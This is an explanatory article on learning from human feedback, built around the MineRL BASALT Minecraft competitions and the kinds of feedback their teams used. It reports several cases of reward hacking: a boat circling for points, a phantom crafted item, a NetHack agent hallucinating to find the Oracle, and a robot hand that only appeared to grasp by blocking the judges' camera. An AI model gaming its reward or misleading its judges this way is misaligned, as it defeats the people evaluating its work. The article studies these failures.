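# Learning from human feedback when a task has no crisp specification: the MineRL BASALT competitions and the kinds of feedback their teams used

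## Why train an agent without a reward function?

Learning from human feedback trains artificial agents on information that people give about what they want, such as a demonstration of the task, a correction, or a judgement of something the agent has just tried. Researchers use it for fuzzy tasks, which people can describe and judge but nobody can write a reliable program to score. In 2021 and 2022 the MineRL BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) competitions tried the approach on four such tasks in the video game Minecraft. Teams had to build agents that find a cave, make a waterfall and photograph it, pen a pair of farm animals next to a village house, and build a new house in the style of the village. The organisers supplied no score for any of the four tasks, and people judged the results from video.

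### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent here is a program that acts in an environment step by step, taking in an observation and picking an action at each step. In BASALT, the observation is mainly the image on a player's screen, and the actions are essentially a human player's key presses and mouse movements. The game advances twenty times a second, so the five minutes human demonstrators had for the waterfall amount to 6,000 steps. A trajectory is the record of every observation and action in one attempt. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action from what it has observed. Today the policy is usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability.

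Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. A programmer writes a reward function, a program that gives a number to what the agent does, and the training procedure shifts the policy towards behaviour that earned high totals. Formally, it searches for the policy $\pi$ with the largest expected sum of rewards,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H} r(s_t)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the environment at step $t$, $r$ is the reward function and $H$ is the length of the attempt. What the programmer meant by $r$ appears nowhere in the expression.

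Programmers can easily reward an agent for winning at chess or, in principle, for finishing a tool in Minecraft. But an untrained agent almost never reaches such a distant goal by chance, so they add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya et al., 2022) used reward shaping to train an agent to make a diamond pickaxe. Its reward function covers fifteen items. The agent earns 1/8 for each of its first eight logs, 1 for a crafting table, 4 for an iron pickaxe and 8 for every diamond pickaxe. These rewards could still mislead the agent. Once it has a wooden pickaxe, the quickest way to earn the cobblestone reward is to dig straight down and leave behind the crafting table, which it needs to make its next tool.

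### When the score and the goal come apart

Most people understand the goal of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, as finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and none directly for progress. When the AI company OpenAI trained an agent on the game's score, the agent circled a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, catching fire and ramming other boats. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that it scored 20 per cent higher on average than human players. This is an example of specification gaming, which means getting a high score from the reward function without doing what its designer intended. Many researchers call it reward hacking.

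DeepMind (2020) describes the boat as a case where reward shaping changed which policy was best. "Potential-based" shaping rewards cannot do this. For example, if an agent gains points for moving forward and loses the same number for moving back, a full circle earns it nothing. With targets that reappear, the agent can gain points on every circle because no loss cancels them.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes a Minecraft case from the diamond-pickaxe work among its 26 anecdotes of surprising machine behaviour. If a player clicks an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory before the crafting grid fills, the item appears in the inventory without having been made. This phantom item is useless, but the reward function counted it. The agent learned to collect the reward for a crafting table this way, and then had no table on which to make a wooden pickaxe.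 The researchers suspect that this is the main reason training from their general model stalled so early; a version first trained on the opening minutes of human games avoided the problem. Unlike the boat's designers, who rewarded the wrong thing, these researchers rewarded a sensible thing, but their program detected it badly.

A flawed reward function remains a problem with more capable agents, which can find exploits that weaker ones missed. Dharna and colleagues report that one agent playing the dungeon game NetHack reached a 40 per cent success rate at finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down, without leaving the first level. It ate a yellow mould, began to hallucinate, and waited until a nearby monster looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had never found this exploit, but that was not evidence that the reward was sound.

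A mathematical result gives reason to doubt that designing a reward function carefully is enough. Call a proxy reward unhackable if no change of policy that raises the expected proxy reward ever lowers the expected true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a theoretical paper from 2022, proves that over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions that rank policies differently can have this property only if one of them is constant, and an agent can learn nothing from a constant reward. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy visits each state, and when two such functions do not increase in the same direction, some change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other. The proof shows that harmful changes are possible but does not estimate how often training will make them, and useful unhackable pairs do exist for finite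 sets of policies.

### Trying to score a beautiful waterfall

BASALT's instruction to its human demonstrators was to "build a beautiful waterfall" and then move to where they could take a scenic picture of it. The contest agent starts in steep hills with two buckets of water and a snowball, and throwing the snowball counts as taking the photograph. Suppose a programmer sets out to score this. (The bad behaviours below follow from the rules of the game; nobody recorded them from trained agents.)

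In BASALT's MakeWaterfall task, the agent must build a beautiful waterfall and then take a scenic picture of it by throwing a snowball. A simple reward function would give one point for placing water. The agent could earn that point by emptying its bucket where it stands, then throw the snowball at whatever is in front of it. Giving a point for every placement would be worse, because the agent could scoop the water up and pour it out again until time ran out, much like the CoastRunners boat that circled a lagoon hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

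So the programmer adds up to one more point, in proportion to how much of the photograph is water. A scenic picture with the waterfall filling 15 per cent of the frame now scores 1.15, but an agent that empties its bucket on flat ground and photographs the puddle from directly above scores nearly 2.

The next term in the reward function adds up to one point for height, with the full point for a drop of twenty blocks or more. The puddle still earns 2 points and the scenic picture earns 2.15, but the agent can earn almost 3 by pouring water over a cliff, climbing down, and taking its picture with its face against the stream.

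Rewarding more and more water caused the problem, so the programmer replaces that term with one for framing. It gives a full point only if water fills between 5 and 30 per cent of the picture and sits near the middle. The scenic picture now earns the maximum of 3, but so do two others. In one, the agent has photographed a natural waterfall after emptying its own bucket somewhere behind itself. The other shows a thin strand of water running down a hillside that the agent has just broken up with its pickaxe.

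A programmer writing a reward function for BASALT's waterfall task can keep refining it, for example by requiring that the water in the picture be the water the agent placed, or by deducting points for scars in the landscape. But each refinement fixes a failure that somebody has already thought of, and each needs its own detector. BASALT's rules forbade teams to read the game's internal state, so a program would have to identify even water and measure height from pixels, and any detector error could reward the agent for something that isn't there. The programmer must also decide how much each term counts, such as how many blocks of height a better view is worth, and still none of the terms measures beauty.

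*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), a public dataset of BASALT demonstrations and judgements, includes an analysis of how people rated the 2022 agents. The program from the team GoUp made waterfalls about as often as human players did, but the judges marked it well down for its choice of location and the quality of its photograph. A reward for placing water would therefore have scored the program as nearly human. This was not specification gaming, because GoUp's program followed a hand-written plan, not a reward function.

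Rohin Shah, the lead organiser, argued in the *Alignment Newsletter* in 2021 that any program that could evaluate the tasks automatically could also serve as a reward function. A task whose reward function is really hard to write therefore needs human judges. A reader suggested splitting the waterfall task into sub-tasks that a program could check, so that people would judge only the beauty. Shah agreed that this was possible in Minecraft, but the organisers had been looking for tasks where this would not be enough.

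The organizers were confident enough to let teams write reward functions. In the online discussion of *BASALT*, the post that presented the benchmark, Shah described this as a test of whether rewards are as hard to write as safety researchers believe. If they are, being allowed to write them should not help. One sceptic replied that the waterfall task looked solvable without machine learning. Shah thought that unlikely, but worried more about hand-written rules for acting than about hand-written rewards. The worry was justified, since hand-written plans played a large part in the winning entries of both years.

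### The reward as evidence

In all of the failures above, training treats the written reward as correct in every situation, including those its designer never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating it instead as evidence about what the designer wants. In the paper's example, a robot must reach a target across dirt and grass. The designer, Alice, rewards reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. She never thinks of lava, but the real terrain contains some, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through it.

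The proposal rests on one assumption, that designers tend to choose rewards which lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. Let $\phi(\xi)$ be a list of features of a trajectory $\xi$, such as the number of steps on each kind of ground, and let a reward be a list of weights $w$ on those features. If $w^*$ are the weights that capture what Alice truly wants, the probability that Alice writes down the weights $\tilde w$ for the training environment $\tilde M$ is

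$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,]\big),$$

where the expectation runs over the trajectories of a robot that follows $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$, and $\beta$ stands for how good a designer Alice is. Bayes' rule then turns this round and gives a probability for each candidate $w^*$ in the light of what Alice wrote.

The training map has no lava, so every possible weight on lava leads to the same route there. The robot therefore learns a good deal about grass from Alice's reward but remains as uncertain about lava as it was before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then have the robot sample several plausible rewards and choose the route that does best under the worst of them, which takes it around the lava. In their simulated grid worlds, such robots entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when the robot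 had no lava sensor and saw only raw measurements of the ground. All the methods did worse when the designer's reward depended on a terrain classifier.

The experiments are small, and no human designers took part in them. The method also needs something close to the true reward among its candidates, which is hard to ensure when the task involves beauty. A robot that plans for the worst case avoids everything unfamiliar, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold too. The method also assumes that the designers' reward leads to good behaviour in "the environment they have in mind". The CoastRunners boat went wrong in the same game its designers trained it on, so the assumption holds only if that phrase means the races they pictured rather than the actual game.

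The central idea does not depend on this method, however. If a written reward is one piece of evidence about what somebody wants, demonstrations and complaints are evidence too, and there is no reason to train on the written reward alone.

### What the organisers hoped for

*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) bases its case for the contest on this idea and gives three reasons to want better methods. One is practical: many useful tasks have no formal specification. Whether a summary is good depends on which details of the article matter. No formula captures that, but earlier work had trained good summarisers from human examples and comparisons. Another example is an assistant whose user, Alice again, orders a diamond necklace without noticing that she will have no money left for the rent. A human assistant would check with her first,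 but nobody can list in advance all the orders that call for checking.

Their second reason is that a legislature could require developers to train AI systems to match the idea of fairness that a "reasonable person" would accept. It cannot usefully require the systems to be "fair" or "beneficial" while nobody can define those words in code. Shah and colleagues apply this to recommender systems, which companies could train to promote what people predict would improve a user's well-being.

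The third reason is value alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue people's objectives. Some researchers argue that a sufficiently powerful agent with a wrongly specified objective could cause an existential catastrophe. An agent that keeps learning its objective from people would at least not start with an incorrect formula.

The legal argument is the most open to objection. Shah and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may reasonably disagree about what improves a user's well-being, and that learning from human feedback can only match a particular person's view of it. A rule based on what reasonable people think would still leave a court or regulator to decide whose feedback counts. The waterfall task has the same problem on a smaller scale, since two judges can want different pictures.

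### Feedback is a proxy too

Training on people's judgements replaces one proxy, the reward function a programmer wrote, with another, the approval of people who can misjudge what they see. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2017 experiment in which people compared video clips of a robot hand learning to grasp an object. The judges saw the scene from a single camera, and the agent learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to have a grip.

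The researchers dealt with this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. The fix shows an advantage of feedback, which is that a person only has to see that the hand is empty, without having foreseen the trick or defined "grasping". Similarly, a judge will mark down a photograph of a puddle from above even if they had never thought of that failure. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of such feedback might have kept the boat from circling. People can also change their feedback as they come to understand the task or as the agent improves. A programmer can revise a reward function too, but has to find a new definition each time, while a judge only has to give another answer.

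That advantage lasts only as long as people keep watching. Reinforcement learning involves far more attempts than anyone could watch, so developers commonly train a reward model, a network that predicts how good people would find a piece of behaviour, and train the agent on its predictions. Between rounds of human judgements, the reward model is a fixed scoring program like any other. It may be accurate for behaviour similar to what people have judged, but its scores for other behaviour are unreliable. A reward model trained only on hillside waterfalls could give the puddle almost any score, and if that score is high, the agent may learn to make puddles before a person notices the error.

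## What kinds of human feedback are there, and what does each tell the learner?

Besides writing a reward, a person can give an agent evidence of what they want in several ways. They can build a waterfall as a demonstration, compare two waterfalls, stop the agent before it digs up a hillside, or describe the picture they have in mind. Shah and colleagues count all of these as feedback, and BASALT's teams could use any of them. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the prize-winners' choices differed. Team KAIROS combined demonstrations with labelled images, and Obsidian used demonstrations alone. NotYourRL tried adding comparisons to its demonstrations, although a simple rule, rather than a person, made the comparisons.

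### What people do and what the learner receives

A person gives a demonstration by doing the task while the computer records it. For the waterfall, that means climbing to a good spot, emptying a bucket over an edge, walking to where the view is best and throwing the snowball. The learner receives up to 6,000 frames, each with the accompanying keys and mouse movements. These show in detail how to act, but not why the player acted that way. If the player steps to the left before taking the picture, the learner cannot tell whether the view was better there or a tree was in the way.

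A comparison is easier for the person to give, since they only watch two attempts and pick the better one. Even someone who can't build a waterfall in Minecraft can do this. The learner receives the two trajectories and the preference, but isn't told whether the winner had the taller waterfall or the better picture, or how clearly it won. One remedy is to ask for the reason too. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) trains on preferences that come with a reason in words.

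Ratings concern a single attempt or a single action. A judge might give a finished waterfall 7 out of 10, or press a "bad" button as the agent walks away from the cliff, and the learner receives a number for that attempt or moment. People find it much harder to keep to a consistent scale than to say which of two things they like better, even though a number seems to carry more information than a preference. They also tend to grade against their expectations, as they did when rewarding and punishing an agent in experiments cited in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020). A modest waterfall might therefore earn praise early in training and a "bad" a week later if the judge has come to expect more.

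Corrections and interventions happen while the agent is acting. A player might take over the controls when the agent is about to pour its water into a hollow, steer it ten blocks up the slope and let go. The learner then has both the path the agent was on and the path the person preferred. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes corrections, which are relative to what the agent did and usually cover a few steps, from demonstrations, which stand on their own and often cover a whole episode. A person can also just stop the agent, for example when it starts to hack at the hillside, but then the learner gets only the moment of the stop.

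Labels describe what is in an image or a state. For its 2021 entry, the KAIROS team labelled 81,888 frames using thirteen tags, such as "at_the_top", "has_mountain" and "good_waterfall_view", as Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2022) report in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks*. More than half of the labels were "none". A network can learn from these labels to recognise a clifftop, but not what to do there. Despite its name, "good_waterfall_view" meant only that the agent had water in view.

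People can also say what they want in words, such as "Put it on a steep face and keep the trees out of the picture." The learner then has to work out which trajectories satisfy the instruction. A literal reading is often wrong. An agent that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but that probably isn't what the person wanted, because someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so.

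Finally, the learner can get information from the state in which people have left the world, even if nobody meant to give any. Jeon and colleagues repeat an earlier example of a robot that can reach its goal over a paved path or a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people have presumably been walking round it, and the robot should too. BASALT offers little information of this kind because the game generates the landscape and no player has changed it. The agent's inventory is an exception, because somebody chose what to put in it. Two buckets of water suggest that water matters, and a single snowball, which the agent throws to take a photograph, suggests that it will take only one.

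### One rule for many kinds of feedback

Jeon and colleagues proposed that a learner can interpret most of this in a single way, as a choice. The person picks an option $c$ from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$, which may be explicit (two videos on a screen) or implicit (everything the person could have done). A grounding function $\psi$ maps each option to behaviour, because a reward function can score a trajectory but cannot score a sentence or the press of a button. The probability of a pick then grows exponentially with the reward of the behaviour it stands for:

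$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\!\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\!\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}.$$

If an option could stand for several trajectories, their average reward replaces $r(\psi(c))$. To apply the rule to a new kind of feedback, a researcher has to specify what the options were and what behaviour each one stands for.

| Feedback | What the person chose from | What each option stands for |
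|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every attempt they could have made | That attempt |
| Comparison | The two attempts on show | The attempt they pick |
| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | +1: what the agent did; −1: what the person expected of it |
| Correction | Every push they could have given | The agent's path, bent smoothly through the corrected point |
| Stopping the agent | Pressing the button or leaving it alone | The path so far and then standing still; or the whole planned path |
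| Instruction | Every instruction they might have used | Any attempt that fits the words, all equally likely |
| State of the world | Every state people could have left behind | The past behaviour that leads to that state |
| Written reward | Every reward the designer might have written | What the agent does in training under that reward |

The last row is the formula that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used for Alice and the lava. In the row for instructions, the rule lets the learner infer that the person probably doesn't want an agent that stands still, because they could have said "Do not move" and chose other words. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) later applied the same scheme to six types of feedback, including ratings and descriptions.

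Image labels are missing from the table, and they fit the rule badly. A person who tags a frame "at_the_top" is describing the picture, not saying how much they want the agent to be there. Jeon and colleagues say that their scheme will not cover every type of feedback.

$\beta$ is the rationality coefficient. At $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows they pick the best option more reliably. A negative $\beta$ would describe somebody who tends to pick the worst. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by assuming that people settle for good enough, so their choices fall short of the best available reward by some average amount $\epsilon$. Of all the ways of choosing that have this shortfall, the exponential rule is the most random (it has the maximum entropy), so it assumes nothing else about the person. A larger shortfall means a smaller $\beta$.

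With only two options, $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$, the sum in the denominator has two terms. Dividing top and bottom by $\exp(\beta r(\xi_1))$ gives

$$P(\xi_1 \text{ preferred to } \xi_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-\beta\,[\,r(\xi_1) - r(\xi_2)\,]\big)}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since the 1950s and developers now use to train reward models. The rewards affect the judge's choice only through the difference between them. If a scenic waterfall is worth 2 and a puddle 0, a judge with $\beta = 1$ prefers the waterfall 88 per cent of the time, and one with $\beta = 0.1$ only 55 per cent. Doubling every reward while halving $\beta$ leaves these probabilities unchanged, so $\beta$ can be interpreted only if the scale of the rewards is known.

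### What one answer is worth

Suppose there are eight ways to do the waterfall task, and the learner is considering two hypotheses about the person. Under A, the first trajectory has reward 2 and the other seven have reward 0. Under B, all eight have reward 0. The learner starts undecided between A and B, and $\beta$ is 1.

The person now demonstrates the first trajectory. Under A, the probability of that was $e^2/(e^2+7) \approx 0.51$, and under B it was $1/8$. Bayes' rule gives

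$$P(A \mid \text{demonstration}) = \frac{0.51}{0.51 + 0.125} \approx 0.80.$$

If the person instead sees the first trajectory next to one of the others and prefers it, the two probabilities are $e^2/(e^2+1) \approx 0.88$ and $1/2$, so

$$P(A \mid \text{comparison}) = \frac{0.88}{0.88 + 0.50} \approx 0.64.$$

The demonstration is stronger evidence because the demonstrator in effect passed over seven alternatives and the judge only one. Someone with no preference would have produced the first trajectory one time in eight, but would have chosen it in the comparison half the time. Further comparisons can make up the difference. If the first trajectory wins against three rivals, and the answers are independent, A rises to about 0.85.

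The order reverses if demonstrating is much harder than judging. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 for the comparison but lower for the demonstration, because the demonstrator struggles with the controls. Once the demonstrator's $\beta$ falls below about 0.34, demonstrating the first trajectory shifts the learner's beliefs less than preferring it does. This is quite plausible in Minecraft, since recognising a good waterfall takes much less skill than building one.

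More surprisingly, it can also reverse when $\beta$ is the same for both. The figure of 0.80 assumes that the person demonstrated the first trajectory, but even if A is true they will show one of the others nearly half the time, which lowers the probability of A to about 0.36. Averaged over everything the person might do, a demonstration and a comparison that includes the first trajectory are almost equally informative at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.5$ the comparison is about one and a half times as informative as the demonstration, and at $\beta = 2$ the demonstration is nearly twice as informative as the comparison. (A comparison between two of the other seven gives no information at any $\beta$, because A and B predict the same answer.) *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) reports this reversal in simulated grid worlds.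 A very noisy demonstrator can show many different uninformative trajectories, whereas whoever sets a comparison can leave those out.

A popular recipe is to start with demonstrations and refine with comparisons. Jeon and colleagues found in simulation that demonstrations were the best feedback to request while the learner knew little, and comparisons were best later. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, similarly found that demonstrations ruled out the most candidate rewards with five pieces of feedback, but comparisons ruled out the most with unlimited feedback. This is because comparisons can rank any two trajectories, including two bad ones that nobody would demonstrate. Both analyses assume the person's choices are free of error, though. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the recipe is not safe in general,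 since the best question to ask depends on how noisy the person's choices are.

### When the model of the person is wrong

Human errors are often systematic, but the rule treats them as random and rarer when more is at stake. A demonstrator with five minutes to make a waterfall may empty the bucket from the first ledge they reach, and a learner that expects only random errors will infer that they prefer low waterfalls. More demonstrations will strengthen this false inference, because hurried players all make the same mistake.

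In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated such cases. In one, a short-sighted person heads for a small nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. A learner that applies the standard rule infers that the near reward is almost as good as the far one. Across the simulations, using the wrong model of the person harmed learning far more than the irrationality itself, and some irrational people were easier to learn from than perfectly rational ones, provided the learner knew how they were irrational. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) raises a related difficulty. Choosing as the rule describes requires perfect estimates of how good each option is, which someone still learning the game does not have.

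The learner can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger bag. A robot that assumes they saw both concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The same mistake can make the learner overconfident in the example with eight trajectories. If the demonstrator knew of only two of the eight, the demonstration carries exactly as much information as a comparison, and the learner's confidence should move to 0.64 instead of 0.80.

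In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, it usually did no harm when the learner was wrong about which options the person had. The median loss was zero for every kind of mistake they tried, but some losses were very large. In the worst kind, the learner wrongly thought the best option was available to the person, and each side's set contained options that the other's lacked. The learner could then mistake the person's choice for the worst one possible and come to believe the opposite of the truth. Comparisons have an advantage here because both options are on the screen, although the judge may still overlook something in the videos.

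A wrong $\beta$ also does harm, mostly when it is too high. Suppose A is true, but the person demonstrates one of the seven worthless trajectories by mistake. A learner with $\beta = 1$ lowers the probability of A to 0.36. With $\beta = 0.5$ it would lower it only to 0.45, but with $\beta = 3$ it lowers it to 0.02, because a high $\beta$ makes such mistakes very unlikely. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that the probability of a suboptimal choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises. They advise anyone unsure of $\beta$ to guess low.

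### Fitting beta to people

Defenders of the rule can answer that it is at least better than assuming perfect choices. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that a learner which assumes people are optimal has no guaranteed tolerance for error in that assumption, while one that uses the noisy rule can tolerate many kinds of error. The value of $\beta$ can also vary. When Jeon and colleagues combine several pieces of feedback, they multiply the probabilities and allow each piece its own $\beta$.

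Ghosal and colleagues tested whether measuring $\beta$ for each type of feedback improves what a system learns. They gave simulated people a known reward to pursue, found the $\beta$ that best explained their feedback, and used that value to infer a different, unknown reward. This worked better than the common default of $\beta = 1$ when people were noisy. It also helped when people were short-sighted or fixed on the most intense moments, even though no value of $\beta$ describes such people correctly, but not when they overestimated their luck. The researchers then tested seven real users, whose controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Fitting $\beta$ improved what the system learned from demonstrations but not what it learned from comparisons, which the users answered almost perfectly. Fitting $\beta$ helped most when the system could choose which type of feedback to ask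 for.

Seven people in a grid world is not much evidence, and the procedure requires a reward that the researcher can write down and give to the person. Nobody has such a reward for a beautiful waterfall. A team could measure $\beta$ on a simpler Minecraft task and hope that it carries over. In the simulations, $\beta$ carried over from one reward to another for short-sighted people, but much less well for optimists.

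Other papers let $\beta$ vary within one type of feedback. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a version of Bradley-Terry in which each annotator has a coefficient for how committed they are, from 0 for random answers to 1 for full attention. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) learns a separate coefficient for each group of values that an answer may reflect.

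*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) goes further and sets $\beta$ separately for every comparison. A language model estimates the probability that the person's choice reflects a known cognitive bias, such as the gambler's fallacy, and the higher that probability, the closer $\beta$ is to zero. The researchers tested this on questions with known right answers, using simulated preferences, three quarters of which favoured the biased answer. A model trained this way answered 67.6 per cent of the questions correctly. Models trained on the same data with a fixed $\beta$ answered about 1.7 per cent correctly at every value tried. This is to be expected, because using one $\beta$ for all the data only rescales the learned scores and doesn't change which answer most of the comparisons favour.

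The gain depends heavily on how well the language model detects the bias. It was over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases the model detected with more than 85 per cent accuracy, but at most one point for the four it could barely detect. The biases also came from psychology experiments in which one answer is correct. But if a human judge prefers waterfalls with a rainbow of coloured wool around them, no experiment can show whether that is a bias or a taste. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule what people said.

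### How accurate does the model have to be?

No model of people will ever be perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the learned reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that this can fail. For any set of demonstrations in a task with continuous actions, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is very far from the one the learner infers. This person is contrived, because they deviate from the model at precisely the actions in the data. Hong and colleagues also show that the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, as long as people's choices respond smoothly to reward. Roughly, this means that once an action has become less attractive as some part of the reward grows, further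 growth must not make it more attractive again. In their grid worlds and in a moon-landing game, which included data from real players, small errors in the model led to small errors in the reward.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also object to measuring error by the distance between two lists of parameters, because two rewards can be close in that sense and still rank behaviour in opposite ways. Using a measure based on how rewards rank policies, they prove that arbitrarily small changes in behaviour can correspond to large differences in reward. Tiny mistakes about how steeply the person discounts the future can also lead to large errors in the inferred reward. A wrong $\beta$, however, does not change the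 ranking, because doubling rewards and halving $\beta$ cancel out.

That is consistent with Ghosal and colleagues' result, because the two concern different situations. Skalse and Abate assume that the learner knows the person's complete policy. With only five demonstrations, $\beta$ determines how much weight each one gets, and a learner that combines demonstrations with comparisons needs the right ratio between their coefficients to weigh one against the other.

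Both sides of the larger disagreement have proved their results, but neither result can be used to predict how large the error will be in practice. The pessimistic theorems cover every possible reward function. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the candidates might avoid some of these theorems, if the true reward is sure to be among those that remain. For a task like the waterfall, nobody can be sure of that, or check that people's choices respond smoothly enough for the optimistic bound to apply.

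Comparisons avoid some of these problems because the learner needs no theory of how the person plans their actions, but the Bradley-Terry model can still misrepresent people's choices. Suppose judges prefer a tall waterfall to a wide one, the wide one to a well-framed one, and the well-framed one to the tall one, by 70 to 30 each time. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, because they form a cycle. If each pair comes up equally often, the best fit gives all three waterfalls the same score and predicts 50 to 50, as if the judges had no preference. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that in such cases training finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to people's answers, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The learned scores therefore depend partly on which pairs people were shown.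 The best fit can even rank answers in the wrong order. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four answers in which preferences favour one pair, as measured by average log-odds, but the best-fitting reward scores that pair lower.

Jeon and colleagues warned that a learner with the wrong model of people could learn a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand. Skalse and Abate advise examining a learned reward carefully before relying on it. One way to do that in the waterfall task is to train an agent on the reward and show people what it builds.

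## How can a contest be run and judged without a score?

BASALT's organisers ranked the agents by showing people videos of what the agents had built. They could have avoided this by choosing a game with a built-in score, which is how researchers often test learning from human feedback. They hide the score from the agent, train it on feedback, and then check how well it scores. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, also replaces the people who give feedback with a program that has access to the true reward, because researchers can't look up a real person's reward function to check what the agent has learned.

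Such a test works only if an agent needs the feedback to score well, and in many popular test games it doesn't.

### Games that give the goal away

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on 48 Atari games without showing them the score. A network predicted the result of each action, and the agent was rewarded only for surprise, with a larger reward the further the prediction was from what happened. This was enough to learn Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. The longer a rally lasts, the more unusual the pattern of remaining bricks becomes, whereas losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. The agent therefore learns to keep the ball in play, which also scores points.

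One version of the curiosity-driven agent outscored random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games, and in some games curiosity did about as well as training on the score. Burda and colleagues had removed the signal that marks the end of a game, because it can reveal too much about how to score well. For example, an agent can reach a high score in Breakout when its only reward is one point for every step it stays alive.

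In their proposal for BASALT, Shah and colleagues cited these results as a reason to avoid Atari. They wrote that curious agents tend to score highly, which slightly overstates the evidence. Outscoring random play doesn't require a high score, and curious agents failed to do even that in some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey. But a good Atari score alone clearly doesn't show how much an agent has learned from people.

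Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling over, has a similar weakness. In one common form of imitation learning, a network called a discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that a move came from the demonstrator rather than the agent, and the agent receives a reward of $-\log(1-D)$ for the move. If the discriminator has learned nothing and always outputs 1/2, the agent receives $\log 2$, about 0.69, at every step whatever it does. The attempt ends when the robot falls, so the agent collects more reward by staying upright longer. Shah and colleagues report that an agent trained on this constant reward scored 1,000 on Hopper, about a third of an expert's score.

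The experiment comes from *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018), which also shows how a reward that is never negative can favour a detour when a task should end quickly. In its example, the demonstrator walks from a start to a halfway point and then on to the goal. An agent that turns back once at the halfway point earns nothing for the step back but gets the reward for the first leg twice. If rewards shrink by 1 per cent a step, the detour earns about 2.4 in total, compared with 1.8 for the demonstrator's direct route.

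In the waterfall task, the agent ends the attempt by taking the photograph, so a constant reward would teach it never to take one. It could stand on the hillside for all 6,000 steps and collect a reward of 0.69 at each step. A curiosity reward might work better for finding a cave, since an agent looking for new sights may well wander into one, but the agent would have no reason to stop there. Shah and colleagues chose Minecraft because people pursue many different goals in the game, and an agent can't tell which one they have in mind from what keeps it alive.

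### The four tasks

Each task consists of a short English description, a starting location and a set of starting items. The table shows the 2022 tasks, with starting items and time limits from the documentation for MineRL, the software through which the agents play. The last column shows the average length of the human demonstrations that Milani and colleagues released.

| Task | Starting place | Items | Time limit | Average human time |
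|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Plains | None | 3 minutes | 60 seconds |
| MakeWaterfall | Steep hills | A water bucket, 20 cobblestones, a stone pickaxe and a stone shovel | 5 minutes | 84 seconds |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Village | 64 fences, 64 gates, and one each of carrot, wheat and wheat seeds to lure animals | 5 minutes | 119 seconds |
| BuildVillageHouse | Village | A stone axe, a stone pickaxe and 64 each of 28 materials | 12 minutes | 391 seconds |

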